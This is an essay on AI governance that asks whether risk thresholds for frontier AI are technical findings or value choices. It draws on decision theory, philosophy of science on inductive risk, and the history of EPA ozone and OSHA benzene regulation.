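# Who decides how much AI risk is acceptable: risk thresholds as technical findings or value choices

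## What is a risk threshold, and what has to be decided to set one?

A risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which an activity should not go ahead without further action. People who work with thresholds disagree about whether setting one is a technical finding or a value choice. When Britain's law commissions asked who should decide whether a driverless car is safe enough, the motor manufacturers' trade body wanted the decision to rest on the "objective outcome" of an approval process, while Scotland's Faculty of Advocates called it "quintessentially a policy decision", according to the Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022). The rules for advanced AI reflect the same disagreement, which is easier to judge if we look separately at each decision that goes into setting a threshold.

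### Risk, capability and compute

In safety work, risk means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, so a risk threshold has to specify both. Acceptable risk is risk that someone with authority has judged tolerable, given the benefits, the alternatives and who bears it. For example, under the threshold in American aviation guidance, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) wrote that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, did not appear to have clear limits of this kind.

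Those companies mostly use capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated AI ability, such as giving significant help in making a biological weapon, that triggers safeguards or a halt. It stands in for a level of risk, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls it a "pseudo risk tolerance". Lawmakers have often used an even less direct measure of risk, the compute threshold, which is based on the number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk.

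Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for harm. More compute has tended to bring more capability, but harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society has prepared. Compute is easy to measure, even before training starts, but it is the least direct indicator of harm. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore treats it as a way to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Evaluations and risk assessments then inform the choice of safeguards.

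Even when a fixed compute threshold serves only as a filter, the models it captures change over time. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Better algorithms also allow capable models to fall below a higher threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the developer Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic now recommends a regulatory threshold of 10^25.

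The newest proposed proxy is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare it across companies and use it to inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but noted that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) added in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game the measure, since one could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly but would be hardly any less dangerous.

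In principle, a risk threshold would justify drawing each of these lines in one place rather than another. A developer or regulator first states how much risk is too much. It then builds a risk model, which sets out the steps from an AI ability to a harm and estimates how likely each step is. It uses the model to work out the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and which safeguards would bring the risk back under it. That level of ability becomes the capability threshold, and a compute threshold can help find the models worth testing for it.

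*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses a sample tolerance of no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It translates this tolerance into two measurable quantities, one for the danger (say, a score on hacking tasks) and one for the strength of the safeguards. Any two of the three determine the third. Without the tolerance, a developer can't work out from a score on hacking tasks how strong the safeguards need to be. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), this is happening in practice, and safeguards become harder to justify and calibrate because developers no longer tie them to concrete harm scenarios.

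### The decisions inside one sentence

Koessler and colleagues give a template for a risk threshold under which an AI system may add at most Y percentage points to the chance that criminals will use it to do economic damage worth X. Anyone who wants to apply it has to set X and Y and make several other decisions, at least nine in all.

| Decision | What evidence can inform | What evidence cannot make |
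|---|---|---|
| Which harms count | How criminals might use the system and what each route would cost | Whether theft, blackouts and deaths fall under one limit, several or none |
| Harm to whom | Where attacks would land and who could least recover | Whether equal losses to a bank and to pensioners weigh the same |
| Over what period | How long an attack takes to prepare | How far ahead a developer must answer for its product |
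| Through which causes | Whether the harm would have happened without the system | How remote an effect may be and still count |
| Against what baseline | The risk with and without the system, or with rival systems | Which of those worlds is the fair comparison |
| In absolute or relative terms | Both figures | Which figure the limit governs |
| At what level (X and Y) | The size of the benefits, the cost of safeguards, what other industries tolerate | How much harm the benefits justify |
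| With how much proof | How wide the uncertainty is | Which mistake is worse, and who bears the burden of proof |
| Who decides | Who has the knowledge and what each party stands to gain | Who may decide on behalf of the people exposed |

Some of the early rows change how strict the limit is, even though they look like definitions. American regulators of rocket launches used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast), then merged them into a single limit of 100 in a million. Overall strictness barely changed, but only because the regulators raised the number when they widened the category. If they had kept 30 in a million for all three hazards together, they would have cut the permitted risk by two thirds.

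The time period and the causal scope work the same way. A limit on harm within twelve months fits a company's business year, as Koessler and colleagues observe, but making a biological weapon can take several years, and a developer using that limit would never have to count the resulting harm. If only first-order effects are in scope, the limit covers fraud victims but not workers who lose their jobs to the system. One can defend either boundary, and I doubt that any amount of incident data would settle the choice.

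Regulators differ most visibly in the level they choose. Koessler and colleagues found three usual ways to choose it: looking at the risks people already accept in activities like driving, copying another industry, and weighing costs against benefits. Copying is the most common, and many regulators have ended up with the same threshold for an individual, a one-in-a-million risk of death per year. But they disagree about accidents that kill a thousand people, for which the accepted frequency ranges from one in a million per year for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to one in a hundred billion per year for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. The different activities may explain part of that hundred-thousandfold gap, but better accident statistics would not close the rest.

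Cost-benefit analysis looks more principled, but it also requires deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how far the cost of safeguards can justify accepting a risk, and how cautious to be when all the estimates are uncertain. Maritime regulators weighed harms against benefits by using company revenue as the measure of benefit, calculating aviation's revenue per expected death, and applying that ratio to ships. Revenue would leave out much of AI's benefit, since a scientific advance may never show up in anyone's revenue.

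### One risk, several verdicts

In a hypothetical case, criminals have a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss with the tools they already have. A new AI system would raise that to 3%, and nobody disputes either figure.

The increase is one percentage point, so the system passes under a limit of "no more than one point", and the change could fairly be called small. It is also a 50% increase, which sounds alarming and would fail a rule against raising any serious risk by more than a quarter. In money, it is $100 million in expected annual loss (1% of $10 billion), which can be compared with the system's benefits. If the system brings in $500 million a year of value, release looks worthwhile, but that comparison ignores whether the people who collect the $500 million are the people who would lose the $10 billion.

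Koessler and colleagues prefer absolute figures because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. This is a good reason not to rely on percentages when comparing different dangers, but it doesn't make expected loss the right summary of a risk. A 1% yearly chance of losing $10 billion averages $100 million a year, yet the loss in any given year is either nothing or $10 billion, and a society may consider one $10 billion loss worse than a hundred losses of $100 million. The Dutch nuclear regulator builds this aversion into its limit by lowering the permitted probability of an accident a hundredfold when the number of deaths goes up tenfold. A rule based only on expected deaths would lower it tenfold.

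Whether the system meets the limit also depends on the period chosen. If each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least one such loss within ten years rises from about 18% to about 26%. That is an increase of about eight percentage points, so the same system that met a one-point limit per year far exceeds a one-point limit per decade.

The baseline matters even more, because developers can choose it strategically. Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to what would exist without it. If rival systems have already raised the yearly chance to 2.9%, the new one adds a tenth of a percentage point, and its developer can call that negligible. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic. For example, if ten successive releases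 each add 0.9 of a point, each passes a one-point limit when compared with the release before, but together they raise the yearly chance from 2% to 11%.

Now suppose the figures are uncertain. The best estimate for the new system is 3%, but experts think anything from 2.2% to 6% is plausible. Two regulators who agree on these numbers would still reach different decisions if one requires proof of danger to block the system and the other requires proof of safety to allow it.

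### Is it worth writing the number down?

Koessler and colleagues favor risk thresholds, with some reservations. A risk threshold is defined by the harm to outsiders, so a harmless model can't exceed it, as it could a threshold based on a proxy. It measures different dangers in common units, such as deaths or dollars, which helps a developer avoid guarding heavily against one danger while neglecting a worse one, though they concede that risk estimates alone would do this too. A threshold also requires someone to act on the estimate. Regulators wouldn't have to prescribe safeguards that may soon be out of date, but they would need considerable expertise to check that companies comply.

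The argument about motivated reasoning is the most relevant to who decides. A company that has finished an expensive model, and then learns that releasing it would add one point of risk, has strong incentives to judge that acceptable. If it had committed beforehand to a limit of half a point, it would have to stop or openly break its own rule.

But a company then has a reason to lower its estimate instead. If its limit is one point and its first estimate is 1.2, it will want to revisit its assumptions, and in a field with so little data it will find some to revisit. Koessler and colleagues accept this objection and add that the result would have a "veneer of plausibility". They suggest that regulators verify the estimates, or that companies bring in outside assessors and give each of them only one step to judge, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it. These remedies seem more necessary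 than Koessler and colleagues suggest, because a limit fixed in advance restrains a company only if someone outside it helps make or check the estimate.

The main objection is that the risk estimates are poor. Forecasters have few incidents to learn from, so they rely on models and expert judgment. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack. Another objection is that developers of general-purpose AI, like producers of electricity, cannot foresee or answer for every use. Koessler and colleagues reply that tort and criminal law already deal with this problem by specifying which effects count.

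Setting a risk threshold also requires difficult value judgments about what a life is worth, how much future generations matter, and how cautious to be. One reply is that companies already make these judgments implicitly whenever they release a model. That is a convincing reason for companies to be open about their judgments but a weaker one for using numbers, since a company could explain its reasons in full without giving a number. Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve.

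### Two framings, and who answers

Under the technical framing, measurement or expertise determines the threshold, or whether a system has met it. The political framing treats the threshold as a choice between values that someone accountable to the public should make.

Each fits part of the template. Once someone has fixed X, Y and the rest, whether a system adds more than Y points is a factual question, though a hard one, and a minister's preferences don't affect the answer. Choosing Y requires a judgment about how much added risk is tolerable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) holds that quantification can move AI governance toward "defensible, testable thresholds". Quantification does make a threshold testable, but to defend it, someone still has to explain why one point is tolerable and two are not.

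People can favor numerical thresholds without treating them as technical findings. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, because companies impose the risk on others and have worse incentives. Campos and colleagues want risk tolerances stated as explicit probabilities, and say that regulators should set them through democratically legitimate processes. They complain that developers now set tolerances implicitly, in ways most outsiders cannot understand.

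Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to a body that can question it and impose consequences. Publishing a threshold does not by itself create that duty. In the hypothetical case, the developer could announce its one-point limit, give its reasons and keep to it, but the people exposed to the $10 billion loss would still have no body through which to challenge the limit. A minister who set the same limit would have to defend it in parliament, unless the minister could say that the test results determined it.

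## Can evidence alone show how much risk is acceptable?

A minister who says test results determined a limit needs a method for deriving an acceptable level of risk from data. Engineers were proposing such methods by the late 1960s, often with nuclear power in mind. By then, philosophers of science had argued for more than a decade about whether a scientist can accept any hypothesis without making a value judgment.

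### Reading the limit off past behavior

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, published *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* in the journal Science. Starr's method, called revealed preferences, is based on the idea that the risks a society tolerates show how much risk it accepts. An analyst plots the risk of death in many activities against their benefits to infer how much risk the public has accepted for a given benefit. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes Starr's two assumptions, that national accident records are good enough to reveal consistent patterns and that the preferences behind them last long enough to be useful for prediction.

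Starr reported three patterns. People seemed willing to accept voluntary risks, such as those of skiing, roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, such as those of the electricity supply. The risk they accepted rose with about the cube of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. And they appeared to use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for judging other dangers. If these patterns had held up, a regulator could have estimated the benefits of a nuclear power station and calculated how much risk to allow.

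Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to Starr's own data and got different exponents. Risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and with about the sixth power for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would therefore justify three and a half times the risk for voluntary activities and about 64 times for involuntary ones. The two fitted lines also cross, so the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk is not fixed at 1,000 or any other value. The involuntary line was fitted to only three activities, because Starr had plotted a fourth point, natural hazards, without assigning it a benefit.

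Starr's inputs were no more reliable. He had based part of the third-power rule on miners' wages, but most of a miner's wage pays for ordinary work. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour for that work and kept only the pay for danger, the curve became roughly a straight line. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American by estimating how much output the country would lose without it. Otway and Cohen started from the utilities' own output and got about $100. They didn't say that either figure was correct, and they acknowledged that Starr had given proper caveats, which later users tended to drop.

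Better data might fix some of these problems, but the method would still rely on the value judgment that people should have to put up with the risks they have put up with in the past. A miner may take a dangerous job because the valley has no other employer, and under this method that would still count as acceptance. As Otway and Cohen point out, people also made these choices with imperfect information, and accident records contain the actual risk rather than the risk people thought they were taking. Car use spread as driving became safer, which Starr interpreted as a social judgment. But disposable income grew about fourfold while car use grew about sevenfold, so perhaps more people drove because they could afford to.

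### Experts, comparisons and formal analysis

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), a team of psychologists and decision analysts working for the American nuclear regulator, compared three kinds of method in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*: professional judgment, comparison with existing risks, and formal analysis. They judged each by seven criteria, including logical soundness, practicality and political acceptability, and concluded that none met them all. They also objected to the phrase "acceptable risk" because, strictly speaking, people accept options, each of which comes with some risk. A risk that is worth taking when every alternative is worse may stop being worth taking when someone invents a safer one, even though the risk hasn't changed. If that is right, studying a danger in isolation can't show how much of it is acceptable.

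Under professional judgment, the people who know the technology best set the limit, using knowledge that isn't in the statistics. The value assumption is that the public would choose the profession's usual balance between safety and cost. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg described how engineers strike that balance. An engineer who is unsure how a new alloy will behave under stress makes the part stronger than it probably needs to be, and how much stronger depends largely on the budget. Someone else sets that budget, so the margin of safety partly reflects what a client was willing to pay.

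Starr's curves and limits copied from another industry both judge a new risk by comparing it with an existing one. This works only if the existing risk was acceptable to begin with, and if the people exposed to the new risk have a similar say in it and get a similar benefit from it. Comparison also considers each new risk separately, so a regulator could approve fifty technologies because each is safer than driving, without ever assessing their combined risk to the public.

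In formal analysis, which includes cost-benefit analysis, the analyst lists the possible consequences of each option, assigns each a probability and a value, and picks the option with the best total. The usual form assumes that gains to some people can make up for losses to others, at rates the analyst has chosen. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, in *A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis*, blames such ethical faults on the users rather than the method, since an analyst can also give weight to fairness or to rights. That is a good defense of formal analysis as a way to lay out a decision, but a method that can accommodate many moral views gives little help in choosing among them.

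### Questions that science can't answer

Each of these methods needs an estimate of the risk, and sometimes nobody can get one. Weinberg coined the word "trans-scientific" for questions that "can be asked of science and yet which cannot be answered by science".

The main example was low-dose radiation. Experiments at high doses showed that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the rate of mutation in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that standard-setting bodies had declared acceptable for the public, would raise the rate by half a percent. Testing that directly at the 95% confidence level would take about 8 billion mice. Indirect evidence suggested that low doses of X-rays had a less than proportional effect, but this too was an extrapolation from higher doses.

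Rare accidents pose the same problem. Engineers estimate the chance of a reactor catastrophe by tracing how failures of individual parts could combine, and might arrive at one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted such figures because nobody can prove that the engineers have thought of every way a reactor could fail. To check the figure by experience, one would have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and would still expect only one accident.

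Weinberg also used "trans-scientific" for questions of value, such as which branch of science deserves more money. This stretches the word to cover two quite different problems. An experiment on eight billion mice could, in principle, show whether 150 millirems of radiation causes more mutations, but no experiment of any size could show whether the increase is tolerable. A letter to Minerva, the journal that had published his article, contained a related complaint. The letter, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, included a request that Weinberg separate the questions science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet.

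Some questions in the "not yet" group stay there for a long time. Forty years after Weinberg's article, Mossman (2012) wrote in *The LNT Debate in Radiation Protection* that scientists still could not determine whether there is a dose below which radiation does no harm. Regulators had been setting dose limits throughout those forty years without knowing the answer.

Weinberg wanted different institutions to handle different parts of a dispute, such as the one over the supersonic airliner. Scientists could settle among themselves whether more sunlight causes more skin cancer. They could only partly determine how the engines' exhaust would affect the ozone layer, so hearings with cross-examination might help. Whether to build the aircraft was a political decision. Weinberg thought scientists had a special duty to say where science ends, but admitted that this is hard for anyone with a position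 to protect. In the bitter quarrel over low-dose radiation, neither side had been willing to say that the question was unresolvable.

Engineers can sometimes make the question of acceptable risk matter less by reducing the risk. By 1972 they could build nuclear reactors that emitted a hundredth of what the original American standards allowed, and regulators were lowering the standards to match. At those levels, people who had disagreed about the old limit had much less to disagree about.

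In the mouse example, 195 million mice would have been enough if the experimenters had accepted 60% confidence. Facts about mice and radiation don't determine what level of confidence to demand.

### How sure is sure enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, built an argument on this point. Earlier writers had said that science involves values because people must choose which problems to study, or because scientists are only human. Rudner thought these arguments weak, since an opponent can reply that such choices come before the science or contaminate it. The argument meant to replace them concerns the reasoning itself:

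1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So to accept one, a scientist must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it should be depends on how bad it would be, ethically, to be wrong.
5. So scientists, in their role as scientists, make value judgments.

Suppose one laboratory tests whether a drug is free of a lethal amount of poison, and another tests whether a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. We would want much more confidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill someone. Using the statistician's usual 5% significance level is also a choice, because it means tolerating a certain rate of false alarms. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction,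 and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Heather Douglas revived the argument in a 2000 article, *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, and extended it to choices that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. Her main case was research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on three occasions and reported different numbers of tumors. A pathologist who counts doubtful slides as cancerous will miss fewer real tumors but raise more false alarms. Someone grading an AI model's half-correct answers about laboratory procedures would face the same tradeoff.

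In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that scientists may use values to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate, given the consequences of a mistake, but may not treat those values as a reason to believe something. The cost of regulation can therefore affect how much evidence of cancer a toxicologist asks for, but it is not evidence that dioxins are safe. Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers of the 1930s and 1940s had hoped to keep at least the testing of theories free of cultural differences, but could not exclude values completely even there.

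### Reporting the probability and stopping there

The natural reply is that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can say how probable a hypothesis is and let somebody else decide what to do. Jeffrey (1956) made the classic case for this view in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* by turning Rudner's argument around. Jeffrey argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, scientists should not accept hypotheses.

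Jeffrey's example was a batch of polio vaccine that has passed a test on a sample. The test gives a definite probability that the batch contains no active virus. That probability may be high enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child. A scientist who declares the batch safe, or unsafe, will give bad advice to one of them. Always using the stricter standard doesn't help, because a standard strict enough for the child is too strict for the monkey. If the scientist reports the probability instead, both can decide for themselves. The difficulty is worse for a general scientific law, since nobody can foresee all the decisions that will depend on it.

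Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of, say, 95% accepts the hypothesis that the evidence supports 95% rather than 90%, and can be wrong about that too. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's objection among the weightiest against a purely probabilistic view of science, and conceded that the view also needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports hypotheses, would be hard to put into practice, and looks nothing like ordinary science, whose textbooks print laws without probabilities. Jeffrey wrote that these problems "may be fatal", though they would not rescue Rudner's view either.

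Douglas's dioxin case is a stronger answer, because a pathologist has to decide how to count the doubtful slides before a toxicologist can calculate a probability of cancer. The toxicologist could calculate it both ways and report both results, but a large study contains hundreds of such decisions, and nobody can report every combination.

Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right about Rudner's original argument and rebuilds it for people who advise governments. An adviser's beliefs may be vague or complicated, but the advice has to take a form that policymakers can use. If the adviser has to choose between "likely" and "very likely" and holds an opinion that falls between them, the choice is about which way to risk misleading the reader. Steele also argues that people who decide only for themselves can act on a hunch without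 putting it into words, whereas an adviser has to put it into words that others will act on.

Gregor Betz defends value-free scientific advice in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). He argues that scientists who are unsure of a claim can weaken it until no reasonable doubt remains. "The risk is 5%" might become "the risk is between 1% and 20%", or just "we cannot exclude a serious risk". A well-hedged statement can be as certain as the everyday facts that people of all political views rely on, so scientists don't have to weigh the consequences of being wrong.

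*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, states that its evaluators could not definitively rule out that most leading models were in the "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risk, a zone that calls for stronger safeguards. A company and its critics could both accept this finding and still disagree about whether to release such a model, if they disagree about who bears the burden of proof.

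Betz's defense therefore works better for advice than for thresholds. A scientist can avoid the value judgment by hedging enough, but whoever has to approve or reject a release cannot. Jeffrey would have agreed, since he wanted scientists to report probabilities and leave the decision to the doctor and the vet. Rudner and Douglas hold that scientists can't avoid value judgments, while Jeffrey and Betz hold that they can and should. On either view, somebody has to supply values before an estimate can be used to decide whether a risk is acceptable, so even the strongest defenders of value-free science give no support to treating a threshold as a technical finding.

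### One estimate, opposite decisions

A short calculation shows exactly what role values play. It uses the rule Jeffrey took as the standard of rational choice, which is to pick the action with the best expected result. Suppose a developer must either release or withhold a system that is either dangerous or safe. Releasing a dangerous system causes a loss of H, for harm, and withholding a safe one causes a loss of D, for delay. The two correct decisions cause no loss.

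| | The system is dangerous | The system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Release it | H | 0 |
| Withhold it | 0 | D |

Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous. The expected cost of releasing it is p × H, and the expected cost of withholding it is (1 − p) × D. It is better to withhold when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × D, which rearranges to

p > D / (D + H).

The cut-off depends only on how bad a wrongful release (H) is relative to a needless delay (D). Someone who thinks a wrongful release is 99 times as bad should withhold the system whenever the probability that it is dangerous is above 1%. For someone who thinks it is nine times as bad, the cut-off is 10%.

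Suppose evaluators estimate the probability at 5% and both people accept that estimate. Delay then has an expected loss of 0.95D for both. The expected loss from release is 4.95D for the person who sets H = 99D, who should therefore delay, and 0.45D for the person who sets H = 9D, who should release. Neither has made a mistake about the evidence, and more testing would change either decision only if it changed the estimate.

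Choosing a cut-off requires a judgment about how bad each error is, and the estimate doesn't contain one. Evidence can inform H and D, for instance by showing how many people an attack would kill or how many patients would wait longer for a new drug. But it can't determine how many months of delay are worth accepting to prevent one death.

Two people with opposite values can still agree on the 5% estimate, so the calculation doesn't prove that it is arbitrary. They can also check the forecasters' record, since about one in twenty of the dangers rated at 5% should turn out to be real. (With catastrophes nobody can wait for enough cases, which is Weinberg's problem again.) Evidence can also settle the decision when values differ. If the estimate were 40%, both people would withhold the system, and if it were 0.1%, both would release it. They disagree only between 1% and 10%. An official who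 can show that the risk lies well outside the range of cut-offs that anyone seriously defends can reasonably say that the evidence settled the matter. If the estimate falls inside that range, the decision also depends on a value choice, which the same claim would conceal.

The rule is also open to dispute. Many statisticians of Jeffrey's day held that some hypotheses cannot justifiably be given a numerical probability. Under the minimax rule, one alternative Jeffrey discusses, decision-makers ignore probabilities and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In this simplified case, they would withhold every system for which H is greater than D, however remote the danger. Jeffrey called the minimax rule "an unprofitable extreme of caution" as a general policy but thought it right in some circumstances, and regretted that nobody had worked out which.

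The expected-cost rule gives equally extreme results when H is enormous. As H grows, the cut-off shrinks toward zero, and if H is infinite, any chance of danger is too much. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on how developers can argue that an advanced AI system is safe, discusses this problem for human extinction, where even a negligible probability seems to make the risk unbounded. It recommends a principle from British safety regulation, under which risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Developers then have to ask whether another precaution is available at a reasonable cost, which they can answer without putting a number on extinction. But they still have to weigh harm against cost to decide what is reasonable, and test results alone cannot show when the next precaution has become too expensive.

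## How did earlier regulators present the choice?

American regulators of the 1970s had to set limits for toxic substances under laws that required them to protect health but seldom specified how much. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) usually presented its limits as the product of science. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, admitted that it could not get a number for one chemical from science, and the Supreme Court threw out its limit for that chemical. British regulators later published the levels of risk they would tolerate.

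### The ozone limit

In 1979 the EPA revised its limit of 0.08 parts per million (ppm) on ozone, the main irritant in smog. The Clean Air Act required the agency to protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety". Its scientists could not agree on a new limit, since the evidence could justify anything from 0.08 to 0.25 ppm. Economic advisers to the White House argued that costs rose and benefits fell sharply at 0.16. An assistant administrator who had come from an environmental group saw no reason to relax the old limit. The agency's head, Douglas Costle, proposed 0.10 and settled on 0.12 less than seven months later. He later told an interviewer that people could have argued against any number, and called the choice "a value judgment".

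By contrast, the agency's official explanation presented the choice as a scientific one. In it, the agency reviewed mostly medical evidence over fifteen pages, conceded that no set of facts could establish an undisputed value, and concluded that the administrator therefore had to exercise "informed scientific judgment". Costle had reportedly postponed a press conference to review more economic data, but the explanation included only four sentences on economics. Industry and environmental groups both sued, and an appeals court upheld the limit because the agency had considered the relevant studies rationally.

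In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, the law professor Wagner (1995) uses this case to illustrate a "science charade", in which agencies exaggerate what science contributed to a standard to avoid answering for the underlying policy decisions. Wagner allows that the agency's lawyers may have advised it to give only scientific reasons. The EPA read the Clean Air Act as forbidding it to consider cost, and a court confirmed that reading in 1980, so an administrator who described the compromise openly would have risked losing the standard. The figure of 0.12 also had some scientific basis, because officials thought the evidence of harm was fairly clear at 0.15, and 0.12 left a margin below that. But the White House and environmentalists disagreed about how wide the margin should be, and readers could not follow that dispute from the published explanation.

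A charade can be unintentional, as when officials hand the whole task to the agency's scientists, who either keep looking for answers that research can't provide or fill the gaps with their own values. In other cases officials decide first and look for the science afterwards. Wagner's main example of this is formaldehyde, which the EPA declined to regulate in 1982, insisting that risk assessment was a scientific matter. Two years later, under a new head who had come in to restore its reputation, the agency found that formaldehyde was a major health risk. It relied on information it already had in 1982, and studies published in between had, if anything, weakened the case for regulation.

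Wagner believes that the charade affects virtually every rule on toxic substances since the late 1970s, but the detailed evidence covers far fewer rules. It comes mostly from other scholars' case studies, and Wagner chose the ozone case partly because it was the best documented. The cases show convincingly that agencies engaged in the charade under presidents of both parties, but they can't show how often.

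### An agency that admitted it did not know

Benzene, a component of gasoline and many solvents, causes leukemia at high exposures. In the 1970s nobody had good data on its effects at or below 10 ppm, the federal limit for workplaces. OSHA's general policy in such cases was to presume that a substance known to cause cancer had no safe level unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could feasibly go. For benzene that meant 1 ppm.

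This policy openly placed the burden of proof on anyone who claimed that a low dose was safe. Justice Stevens (1980) pointed out in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* that it also meant OSHA did not need any evidence of a leukemia risk at 10 ppm. The new limit would have required about $266 million of equipment and roughly $200 million in first-year running costs, and would have reduced the exposure of about 35,000 workers. In petroleum refining, which employed 300 of those workers, the cost was $82,000 per worker. The justices also knew that rejecting the limit could lead to deaths. "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result," Stevens told a lawyer at the hearing, according to *Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case*.

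The court struck down the limit by five votes to four. Stevens wrote for a plurality, a group of justices who agreed on the result and most of the reasons but fell short of a majority. They held that OSHA must first find that a substance poses a "significant" risk at existing exposures and that a lower limit would reduce it. As examples, they said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant, but that if regularly breathing gasoline vapor carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and do something about it.

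The risks in these examples differ by a factor of a million, and the plurality left the agency to choose a point between them. It added in a footnote that OSHA needed substantial evidence that a risk existed, but that the decision to call it significant would rest largely on policy. So the court required an estimate of the risk but did not treat the threshold as a technical finding. Justice Rehnquist, who supplied the fifth vote, thought elected representatives should make the choice, not the agency or the court. In his view, Congress had avoided it by telling OSHA to protect workers "to the extent feasible".

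Agencies responded mainly by producing more numbers. Wagner reports that OSHA began to calculate precise cancer risks, even though it knew the results could vary a millionfold depending on the model, and that other agencies felt compelled to do the same. The requirement also gave regulators a reason not to act. In 1985 OSHA considered the dust in cottonseed mills, which all the medical experts agreed was more than a nuisance. According to a Department of Justice brief, the agency found too little evidence that the dust posed a significant risk that lower limits would reduce. The Consumer Product Safety Commission lost a case in 1983 because it had relied on a single experiment to regulate formaldehyde insulation, and it did not try to regulate another toxic product over the next eight years.

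In 1987 OSHA again set the benzene limit at 1 ppm, this time with an estimate that exposure over a working lifetime would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers at 10 ppm and about 10 at 1 ppm. This gives the plurality's demand some support, because OSHA could now show that the risk at 10 ppm was far above any cut-off that people seriously defend. But workers exposed near the old limit had waited nine years for the same 1 ppm limit. The judgment had mentioned a risk of one in a thousand only as an illustration, but OSHA has come to use that figure, measured over a working life, as its guide to what is significant, much like a threshold.

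### Why agencies call policy science

Wagner argues that an agency acting in its own interest has every reason to follow the EPA's approach to ozone and almost no reason to follow OSHA's approach to benzene.

One political reason is that Congress passes vague laws and leaves officials to trade lives against jobs. Voters want both less regulation of business and almost complete safety from toxic substances, so an official who states the tradeoff plainly will anger somebody. Surveys also found that people would much rather trust scientists than the executive branch to make decisions.

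Procedure adds to the pressure because American agencies must invite public comments on a proposed rule and answer the significant ones. One EPA proposal on new chemicals drew 192 commenters who raised 400 issues, and the agency spent $600,000 on economic analysis alone to defend it. Fewer people can object to a highly technical explanation. Those who can, such as trade associations and national environmental groups, employ their own scientists. They rarely expose the charade, because they gain more by calling the agency incompetent than by arguing about how much money society should spend to prevent one cancer.

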